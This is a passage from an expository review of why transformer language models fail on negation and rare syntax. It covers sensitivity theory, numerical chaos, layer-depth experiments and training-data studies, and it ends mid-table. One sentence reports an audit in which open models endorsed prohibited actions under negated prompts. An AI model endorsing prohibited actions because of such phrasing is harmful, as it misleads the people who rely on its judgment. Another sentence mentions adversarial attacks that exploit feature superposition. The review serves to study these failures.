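Only one of the two formulas for negation in the first section makes a second "not" reverse the answer again. The low-sensitivity bias favours the other formula, so a network trained on the four phrases would tend to classify "not not good" as negative.

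*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the bias can determine which cue a model relies on. A small attention model was given artificial texts in which two cues predicted the label: a special token, and the majority among several common tokens. The model relied on the special token when it appeared three times and the majority had a margin of one, and on the majority when the special token appeared once and the margin was seven. In both cases it relied on the cue that was harder to overturn by changing one token. A single "not" in a text full of positive words has the same disadvantage as a special token that appears once.

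Current language models make errors of this kind. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, where the correct answer to one was wrong for the other. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9 to 62.6% of cases. When it did change, the new answer usually belonged to the right category, so the models typically failed by repeating the same answer, not by producing a random word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

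These results fit the prediction, but they don't confirm the proposed cause. A single "not" creates a function of low sensitivity, which a transformer can easily learn. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models respond to negation internally, but that the response often fails to reach the output. Accuracy on negated prompts rose when the researchers disabled parts of the network that carried shortcuts. The *Benchmarking* paper also found large differences in accuracy between negation with a prefix and negation with "not". Sensitivity can't explain this gap, because the two forms had the same meaning, but differences in the training data could.

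Double negation has a similar ambiguity. After "Ann has a car", a later "it" can refer to the car, but after "Ann doesn't have a car" it normally can't. A second negation makes the reference possible again. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025), three of the models had trouble with the second negation, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B preferred the single negation to the double one. The researchers suggest that double negation may be more complex and less frequent. When they added "in fact", most models handled double negation better, but all of them now preferred the negated sentence to the plain positive one. The models seem to have reacted partly to the contexts in which "in fact" usually appears. People also misread stacked negations, as in the depth-charge sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties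 on Complex Structures* (2025) uses as a test item.

### Short sentences and long strings

The theorems of Hahn and Rofin and of Kövér and colleagues concern strings that grow without limit, but few sentences contain more than two or three negations. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers can learn parity on up to 20 symbols. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from handling as many negations as a person is likely to write in a sentence. If a model fails on three, the cause is more likely to be a lack of examples or a shortcut.

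The theorem of Kövér and colleagues may limit transformers only on long strings. It also rules out the function that returns the first symbol of a string, because changing that symbol always changes the output, yet their transformers learned this function perfectly on strings of 100 symbols. For a model the size of the original transformer, with vectors of 512 numbers and six layers, the theorem's formula gives n^37.6 strings of sensitivity zero. This exceeds the total number of strings, 2ⁿ, until n reaches about 310, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter strings.

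The proofs also leave out some features of language models. Hahn and Rofin studied transformers that read in both directions, and their theorem describes the error around a solution, not how training reaches it. Evidence from real text is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find transformers consistently less sensitive than LSTMs on two sets of film reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues used a different measure, adding a little random noise to the vector of one token at a time, and found transformers less sensitive on language tasks.

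### Working through a sentence in steps

A model can avoid doing one highly sensitive computation by writing down intermediate results. For the stacked sentence about the film, it can start from "good" and work outwards. "True" leaves this as good, "false" makes it bad, "true" leaves it bad, and "false" makes it good again. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next word. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit, however long the string is. When they trained transformers to compute parity this way, the solutions were no longer delicate, even at about 300 symbols.

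Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder task, in which the model must also discover which symbols count. If the model is trained only on final answers and the gradients contain small worst-case errors, it can do little better than guess unless the number of training steps grows faster than any power of the string's length. On random strings, the parity of one set of symbols is uncorrelated with the parity of any other set, so a nearly correct choice of symbols scores no better than a completely wrong one. The limit applies to a wide class of models trained with gradients, whatever their depth. When the model was also trained on the correct intermediate results, a one-layer transformer could learn the task in a single weight update.

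### How sensitive real language tasks are

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) adapted the measure to ordinary text. Its version, block sensitivity, reflects how many separate parts of a text, each one or more words long, could flip the label if changed. It gives more weight to likely replacements. One language model proposed the replacements, and for most tasks another, RoBERTa, labelled the altered texts.

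"A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93 for sensitivity, because the adjectives support one another and only one part could flip the verdict. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 and had three such parts. Replacing "funny" with "bleak", for example, makes it negative. Across 15 tasks, text classification mostly scored below 3. Three tasks that require reasoning had the highest averages, including deciding whether one text follows from another. Estimates based on human labels closely matched those based on RoBERTa's. Most real tasks are therefore much less sensitive than parity on a string of the same length.

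Simple models did worse on more sensitive tasks. Across tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM. For RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, it was −0.05. Within sentiment analysis, however, RoBERTa was also less accurate on more sensitive sentences, which tended to mix positive and negative phrases. Sentence length did not explain the difference in accuracy.

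## Measurements inside trained models

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The float32 format keeps about seven, so 1 + 0.00000001 gives exactly 1. This means the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.00000001 to 1 ten times, one at a time, still gives 1, but summing the ten small numbers first and then adding the total to 1 gives 1.0000001. Graphics processors change the order of their additions depending on how many requests they handle at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers inside a model, and each layer may enlarge or shrink the difference.

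### How tiny differences travel through the layers

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the embeddings of prompts and measured the effect on the final vector, which the model compares with its vocabulary. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with general-knowledge questions and harmful requests as prompts. Their measure is the directional condition number,

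κ = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε,

where x is the input embedding, v a direction of length 1, ε the size of the change and f(x) the final vector. The double bars stand for length. If κ is 100, a change of 0.001 in the input becomes a change of 0.1 in the final vector.

In calculus, κ approaches a single value as ε shrinks, but on a computer it depends heavily on ε. Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the constant regime, ε is so small that rounding removes the change and the final vector stays exactly the same. In the chaotic regime, observed at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the change remains but triggers rounding errors that outweigh it, so growth is similar in every direction. In the signal-dominated regime, for example at ε = 0.1, the change outweighs the rounding errors, and its effect depends on its direction, as it does in calculus.

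They also increased ε in many tiny steps and divided the movement of the final vector at each step by the size of the step. The median of these ratios was 0, but the means for the different models and sets of prompts ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁶. The means are so large because rare, small jumps are divided by tiny steps. For example, if the steps are 10⁻¹² wide and one in 1,000 moves the final vector by 0.0001 while the rest change nothing, the ratio for that one step is 10⁸, so the mean is 10⁵ and the median is 0. Over a whole series of steps, the final vector moved on average by at most 0.0001 to 0.015.

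Much of the measured sensitivity also came from rounding rather than from the function that the network computes. For one prompt, a single measurement of κ exceeded 900, although the maximum derived by calculus is 615. Averaging 100 runs with a little added noise lowered the result to about 600. Computing with more digits moved the chaotic regime to smaller values of ε but did not remove it.

### The logit margin

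These movements change the next token only if the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the model's top two tokens, is very small. If the vocabulary vectors of those two tokens are a distance of 2 apart, moving the final vector by 0.0001 changes the margin by at most 0.0002, and moving it by 0.015 changes the margin by at most 0.03. The average margins in the experiment were between 0.54 and 0.98.

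To see what happens without a clear favourite, Islam and colleagues altered the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the two highest-scoring tokens were almost tied. They tested a grid of points around it, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring points gave different tokens, and the areas where one token won formed roughly 800 separate patches. The spacing is close to the smallest change that survives rounding, so almost every step introduces new rounding errors, and near a tie these errors determine which token scores highest.

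Replacing a word normally moves its embedding many millions of times further than 10⁻¹⁰, so rounding errors have little effect on the result unless the new sentence also leads to a near-tie.

### Chaos in generated text

A model generating text receives its own chosen tokens as input, so a tiny internal difference can have no visible effect until it changes a token. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They changed the prompt's embeddings by a total of 0.00025 to 0.0005 and always took the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the original and altered runs produced the same text for a while, and the internal difference could shrink during that time. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

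Within a single pass, the difference grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Attention and the feed-forward blocks could both enlarge it, and normalisation counteracted this. In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the original change, as it is for a smooth function, and the jump came from choosing a token. The researchers traced the texts of only one model, but found the same pattern across the layers of a second.

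In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed a weighted mixture of token embeddings back into the model instead of choosing one token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the mixture is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". The prompt stays fixed, and the new mixture replaces the previous one at every step. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, meaning that small differences kept growing and no repeating pattern appeared. A typical growth rate in the smallest model was 0.3 per step, which multiplies a difference by e^0.3, or 1.35. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.01 after about 107 steps.

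The growth at each step depends partly on competition between tokens. In a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, with two candidate tokens, the final stage multiplies a small difference by up to

p(1 − p) × d² / T,

where p is the probability of one token, d the distance between the two embeddings and T the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities more evenly when it is high. At T = 1, a tie gives p(1 − p) = 0.25, but a logit margin of 4.6 gives 0.0099, about 25 times less.

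Jones also proved that in such a model the loop could not cycle or become chaotic if the layers passed their input on unchanged, so chaos requires the network's own computation. But larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models tended to damp differences more strongly without any intervention in their layers, although a model with 14 billion parameters was chaotic at more temperatures than one with 7 billion.

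To test the effect of rounding, Jones ran loops twice in the smallest model, changing only how the processor grouped the requests. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in 7 of 192 repeating ones. These runs used about 16 digits of precision. With bfloat16, a format with two or three digits, almost all the loops diverged within a step or two.

Final answers changed less often. When Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems by always taking the most probable token, a different grouping changed 2.3% of its answers. For three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, 10 to 22% of answers changed, but none of the changes were among the 477 answers that both runs completed within the length limits. In another test, accuracy on multiplication was 7.1 percentage points lower for prompts with chaotic loops, but this gap disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

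These three studies explain why one model can give two answers to the same prompt. None of them tested rare syntax, so they do not show whether rare constructions produce small logit margins more often than common ones.

### Reading a word too early

A model can also misread a sentence because of the order in which its layers work. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) translated the state after each layer into a guess at the next token. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third after the last layer. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early guesses. A model therefore starts from something like overall word frequencies and needs further layers to account for the context.

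Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) argue in *Racing Thoughts* that some errors arise because this takes too long. In their example, a man who is going fishing walks over to "the bank", and the model has to say whether he can use a cash machine there. The model has to work out from "fishing" that "bank" means a riverside, and the tokens of the question have to get this meaning from the "bank" token. Both processes run at the same time, and at each layer a token can use only what the preceding layers have computed for the earlier words. If the question's tokens get their information from "bank" at layer 15 but the model doesn't identify it as a riverside until layer 25, the correct meaning arrives too late. The researchers call this a race condition, a programming term for errors that occur when parallel steps finish in the wrong order.

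The researchers tested the idea mainly on Gemma-2-9b, with questions about ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions. Each item had two yes/no questions with opposite answers, and the model had to get both right. It almost always did when the prompt contained only the clue and the question, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences.

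Several measurements suggested that the model interprets the ambiguous word only within a limited range of layers. Attention from the question to the word peaked in the middle layers, and from about layer 20, roughly halfway through the network, the researchers could predict the model's answer. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the clue in the early layers, but blocking it in the second half of the network made no difference.

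Copying the vector for the ambiguous word from a later layer back into an earlier one also raised accuracy. The improvement was similar when the copied vector was kept fixed through the layers in between, so the extra computation was not the reason. Each pair of questions counted as a success if any of the many layer combinations tried worked, which favours the method. Random noise, with many attempts per pair, helped much less.

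This is the most direct evidence in this section that a layered design can itself cause a misreading. A model may answer wrongly because it formed the right meaning too late. This does not explain every error, since in some failures the correct meaning did not appear in any layer that the researchers examined. They also designed their prompts to be difficult for the model, using ambiguous words and misleading associations rather than rare constructions, so they did not test whether an unusual construction takes more layers to resolve.

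### Superposition and interference

The vector at each position has to represent many properties, such as the language of the text and whether the subject is plural. Researchers call these properties features and often treat each one as a direction in the space of possible vectors. Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect one another, but a space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions that are all at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are not all at right angles.

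*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Their task is to compress a list of features f into a shorter vector x and then recover the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the two steps as

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where W is a weight matrix, Wᵀ the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and b a constant for each feature. When each feature was active only rarely, a network fitted five of them into two dimensions by arranging their directions like the corners of a pentagon.

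Suppose that the corners are A to E in order, that each direction has length 1 and that b is −0.31. The network then recovers these values:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature comes through, although weakened. When A and C are active together, both vanish and B appears in their place. This interference occurs because ReLU removes the small overlaps that a single feature causes, but the overlap here is too large for it to remove.

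Such an arrangement can still fit the training data well. If A and C each occur independently in one input in a thousand, they occur together in one in a million, so errors on the pair barely affect the average loss. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can learn to superpose features that rarely occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less added error. A rare construction could therefore cause trouble even if each of its features is familiar. In "a beautiful five days", for instance, a model has to use the features for a singular article and a plural noun together in one phrase, but toy models cannot show whether these features interfere in a real language model.

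Language models have to share dimensions somewhere. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. According to the same paper, interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active in each one, but an attacker can create combinations that never occur naturally. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that typical interference can be small even when directions overlap, and cautions that a formula for such attacks doesn't prove that superposition causes the vulnerability.

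Extra dimensions should reduce interference between features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that error fell roughly in proportion to 1/width in toy models with strong superposition. This interference comes from limited width and from which features occur together in the data, not from the number of layers.

According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), evidence from inside language models is still indirect. The researchers changed the vectors in an early layer of six open models and measured the effect near the end. Small changes had little effect, so the later layers seem to correct some errors. The models were more sensitive to changes along a single meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, than to changes along a mixture of two. By the researchers' formula, a change along an even mixture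 had to be about 5% larger to have the same effect, while mixing random directions made almost no difference. This is consistent with the models preserving features and suppressing interference, but the researchers cannot check which directions are the models' true features.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether errors are more common when concepts have overlapping directions. They trained small models on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", and left many combinations out of the training data. The models failed more often on commands whose parts had directions close together. In larger language models, the angle between two concepts' directions also predicted failures on questions that combine two facts and on facts requested in another language. These results are correlations, and a shortage of training examples could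 cause both the overlap and the errors.

### Two readings of a garden-path sentence

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network for separating superposed features. It rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction to work out what it represents.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used this tool to study garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later words rule out. The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, features for both readings were active at once, so the model had not discarded the less likely one.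 When the researchers switched off features that detect objects, strengthened those that detect subjects and adjusted those for the ends of clauses, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

Other influential features, including one that responded only to the word "the", had no clear connection with either reading. The features Hanna and Mueller identified also do not account for the model's full behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the features reproduce that behaviour, the sets for two types of sentence scored 0.20 and 3.48.

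The researchers then gave the larger Gemma-2-2b complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model usually answered correctly, but the features it used overlapped by at most 0.2% with those that had guided its next-word predictions. Changing the earlier syntactic features hardly affected the answers. Many of the features that mattered for the answers favoured "Yes" or "No", and some of these responded to phrases such as "Of course". A model can therefore represent a sentence's structure but make little use of that structure when answering a question about the sentence.

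### Better generalisation from part of a network

Compositional generalisation means understanding new combinations of familiar words and structures. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". One test attached such phrases to the indirect object instead, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

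The network translated 99.9% of new sentences with familiar structures correctly, but only 47.0% of those with the new structure. By switching off some of the weights, the researchers found a subnetwork that reached 91.4%. In another test, where the phrase modified the subject, accuracy rose from 0 to 57.0%, with large differences between training runs. The search for each subnetwork used examples of the new structure, so the network did not generalise entirely without help. But the researchers only switched weights off, without retraining the rest, so the network had already learned much of what it needed and other weights were interfering.

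The subnetwork did not simply apply a general rule of grammar. When Kumon and Yanaka erased the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, the subnetwork's accuracy fell much less than it should have if it depended on such a rule. They then added training sentences in which a relative clause, such as "who is crying", modified an indirect object, and the whole network did much better on the original test.

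## Training experiments that vary the number of layers

Researchers can train models of different depths and give them the same test to find out whether extra layers help or harm a model on unfamiliar syntax. But each extra layer adds weights, so deeper models are usually larger, and larger models tend to do better on grammar anyway. The review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) found this pattern in scores from 25 papers that used BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. Comparing a small shallow model with a large deep one is therefore a poor test of depth.

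### Deeper models of the same size

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept size constant by making deeper models narrower. They built transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights). Within each size, they removed units from the feed-forward blocks to make room for more layers. The widths of the 134-million models follow the rule

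layers × (feed-forward units per layer + 1,024) ≈ 36,864,

where 1,024 stands for the attention weights that every layer needs. A model with 12 layers has 2,048 feed-forward units in each, while one with 32 layers has only 128.

The researchers first trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 layers for the three sizes. At the largest size, perplexity fell from 28.4 with one layer to 18.6 with two and 14.4 with 24. Beyond the best depth it rose slightly, roughly where the feed-forward block became narrower than the vectors it receives. Results for the deepest models therefore reflect narrowness as well as depth.

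### New words in old patterns, and new patterns

The researchers next fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a specific task. One of the four tasks was COGS, in which a model translates an English sentence into a formula for its meaning. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes, slightly simplified,

cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4).

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The formula means that the hedgehog (x1) ate (x2) the cake (x4).

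COGS tests two kinds of generalisation. In lexical generalisation, a familiar word appears in a familiar pattern, but in a role it never had in training. If "hedgehog" was only a subject in training, the test might include "The girl saw a hedgehog". In structural generalisation, the pattern is new. Phrases like "on the bed" follow only objects in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", but the test also attaches them to subjects, as in "The hedgehog on the bed ate the cake". Other structural items nest phrases or clauses more deeply. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026), the training sentences have up to two levels of nesting and the test sentences three to twelve.

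The table shows the percentage of test sentences that the models got entirely right, with one run per depth. The last two columns cover another of the four tasks, turning active sentences into passive ones.

| Layers | COGS, 134M | COGS, 374M | Passives, 134M | Passives, 374M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 29.9 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 59.3 | 89.8 |
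| 6 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 49.4 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| 12 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| 32 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 94.8 | 90.2 |

On COGS, most of the improvement came from the first four to six layers. On a version of COGS with simpler formulas, and on questions about US geography, two to four layers were enough.

Deeper models also predict ordinary text better, which could by itself explain why they generalise better. To check this, Petty and colleagues took copies of the deeper models saved earlier in training, when their perplexity matched that of a finished shallower model, and fine-tuned them on COGS. The deeper models still did better, up to six layers. Deeper models also did better when the researchers compared models with equal error on familiar COGS sentences. Each check used only one run per depth, but both indicate that the first few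 layers help with unfamiliar sentences independently of how well the model handles familiar ones.

The improvement was almost entirely lexical. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on new structures, and *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) puts their accuracy on these near 0%. This is hard to see in the overall score. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that 18 of the 21 categories in COGS are lexical and only three are structural. If every category counts equally, a model that solves all the lexical items and none of the structural ones scores 86%.

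This failure occurred in both shallow and deep models, so adding layers neither caused nor fixed it. In the experiment by Kumon and Yanaka described earlier, including sentences with a related structure in the training data helped a great deal.

### Rules that depend on sentence structure

The passive task tests whether a model has learned a rule of grammar or a shortcut. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) give the training example "The raven observed the newts near the yak", which becomes "The newts near the yak were observed by the raven". A model could learn to move either the object or the second noun to the front, and both rules give the right answer throughout training. The test sentence "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock" separates them, because its second noun is "ravens" but its object is "peacock". The object rule is called hierarchical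 because it depends on how words group into phrases, while the second-noun rule is called linear because it depends only on word order.

In Petty and colleagues' results, models with one layer never produced the right passive, and those with eight or more usually did. Between those depths, accuracy varied erratically. At 374 million parameters, it was 89.8% with four layers, 18.8% with six and 84.3% with eight. Each depth had only one run, so we can't tell an effect of depth from chance in training, and in other experiments deeper models split into two groups depending on the seed.

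In this task, as in COGS, phrases like "near the yak" follow only objects in training but follow subjects in the test. Deep models mostly handled the new pattern when they had to write a passive sentence but failed when they had to write a formula. One likely reason is that web text contains many passive sentences with such phrases but no COGS formulas. The same model can therefore find a sentence pattern familiar in one task and new in another.

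Mueller and Linzen compared adding layers with other ways of enlarging a model. They changed one dimension at a time in variants of T5, a transformer with one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. They then fitted a line relating accuracy to the number of parameters, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 for parameters added through extra layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward blocks and 0.13 for longer vectors. A wide model with four layers per stack had more parameters than a narrow one with twelve, but was only about as good at forming questions and much worse at forming passives.

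Greater depth does not always help. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small models with 2 to 10 layers directly on such tasks, without any web text, using ten seeds for each depth. Most models of middle depth learned the hierarchical rule, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The length of training also mattered, because accuracy on new structures kept rising long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. Earlier studies had stopped at that point and reported less than 20% on new structures, but with longer training the average across seeds reached 80%. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, found that going from one layer to ten made almost no difference to accuracy on unfamiliar combinations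 in artificial commands like "jump twice".

The training text can matter as much as the number of layers. Mueller and Linzen trained models on either 5 million words of speech addressed to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them to turn statements into questions. They counted how often the model moved the right verb to the front:

| Layers per stack | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
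|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

With two layers per stack, the model trained on simple speech did as well as the Wikipedia model with sixteen, despite being trained on half as many words. With eight layers per stack, models needed 100 million words of general web text, or a billion words of Wikipedia, to get clearly more than half of the questions right. Adding the speech to a larger Wikipedia corpus did not help. The researchers suggest two explanations, that simple text has fewer different words and that it has more short, unambiguous sentences, but they did not test them separately.

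### How much of their depth large models use

A model may have many layers without using them for successive steps of a computation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Layers in the second half mattered for predicting the next token, but skipping one had little effect on predictions of later tokens. These layers seem mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than compute results for later use.

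If a model solved problems in steps from layer to layer, harder problems should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and with questions that combine several facts. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, did not rise with difficulty. They also tried to predict the internal vectors of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger. The deeper model apparently spreads a similar computation over more, smaller steps.

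Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where this change in the layers' role occurs. Around the middle of a network, many layers partly cancel what is already in the vector, while later layers reinforce it. They defined effective depth as the layer where cancelling gives way to reinforcing. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, this was layer 43 for completing everyday descriptions and layer 46 for school and competition mathematics. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it was usually between 56 and 75% of the way through the network. Training a model to write out long reasoning did not make its effective depth later. The researchers caution that some of their measures are unstable. Another of their measures placed the effective depth of a small model at layer 1 for school mathematics but at layers 20 and 24 for the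 other two tasks.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report results that partly conflict with those of Hu and colleagues. Curth and colleagues gave models chains of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked how the first and last person are related. Chains had two to ten links, and the answer was always one token. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

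The pattern was clearer after fine-tuning all of a model's weights on the task, but these models then did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned did not have this problem. The researchers suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers for chains of the lengths in training, which left none for longer ones. If so, some failures on deeply nested input come from having too few layers, and testing could find the length at which they begin.

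Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that most layers work like a group of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. In data from about 200 models, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth, so doubling the layers about halves it. This averaging makes a network steadier, whereas the sawtooth in the theory of depth arises because each layer folds the previous layer's output. But Liu and colleagues studied the average over all tokens, so a model could still process a few rare sentences differently.

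### Larger models, and models with less non-linearity

Larger-scale comparisons have measured how well models predict text, not how they handle new structures. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters, one with 36 layers and one with 9, and finds the deeper one consistently better. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report that at about 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers did worse than one with 32, with a perplexity of 11.2 against 10.0. This comparison is weak because they trained each model only once and give two different sizes for the deeper one, 6.38 and 7.08 billion. The two results are compatible if models do best at an intermediate depth, as Petty and colleagues' smaller models did.

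All these experiments vary depth and non-linearity together, because every added layer brings its own activation function, softmax and normalisation. Other experiments have removed non-linear steps. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), a deep network with no non-linear step before the final softmax had a perplexity of 115, worse than the 67.6 achieved by a program based on counts of five-word sequences. *AERO* (2024) trained a small transformer on computer code with softmax and normalisation but no activation functions in its feed-forward blocks, and its perplexity was about 26% higher than with them. But *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) made five middle feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Medium linear without raising perplexity, so not every layer needs its activation function.

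Perplexity can miss effects on grammar. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gave a 125-million-parameter model a different non-linear step. By the end of training, the model almost matched the standard model's perplexity, but its disadvantage on BLiMP had grown. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), replacing layer normalisation with another non-linear function lowered accuracy on three kinds of agreement from 76.6% to 73.2%. Both experiments exchanged one non-linear step for another, and agreement is among the most common patterns in English, so neither tested how less non-linearity affects rare constructions.

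## Training experiments that vary the data

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and change the training text. They choose a construction, write a search pattern that finds it in a corpus, delete or alter the matching sentences, and train a model from scratch on the result. They also train a model on the original corpus and compare the two on minimal pairs. Because both models have the same layers and activation functions, any difference in their scores must come from the text or from chance in training. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much chance contributes.

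The search pattern has to be thorough, because a few missed examples might be enough to teach a model the construction. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) therefore uses filters that also delete doubtful matches. Two of these filters removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences in a corpus of 100 million words. Computing time is a greater constraint than lost text. Every edit to the data requires new training runs, so most of these experiments use small models.

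### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used this method on phrases like "a beautiful five days", made up of an article, an adjective, a numeral and a plural noun. They trained their models on BabyLM, a corpus of dialogue, subtitles, books and encyclopedia text. It has 100 million words, which is meant to be about as many as a person encounters while growing up. A pattern search found 2,448 examples of the construction in the corpus's 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02%. The models had 12 layers and 97 million parameters, and the results are averages over three seeds.

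The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated above 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, none of which occurred in the training text. Each phrase came with four faulty versions. For "a whopping ninety pages", these would be "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages".

Raw probability is a poor score for this test, because a phrase with fewer or more common words is usually more probable whatever its grammar. Misra and Mahowald used the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) instead:

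SLOR = (1/n) × ln(P_model / P_words).

Here n is the number of tokens in the phrase, P_model is the probability the model gives the phrase after the preceding words, and P_words is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies in the training corpus. The table shows the calculation with made-up probabilities, counting each word as one token.

| Phrase | P_model | P_words | SLOR |
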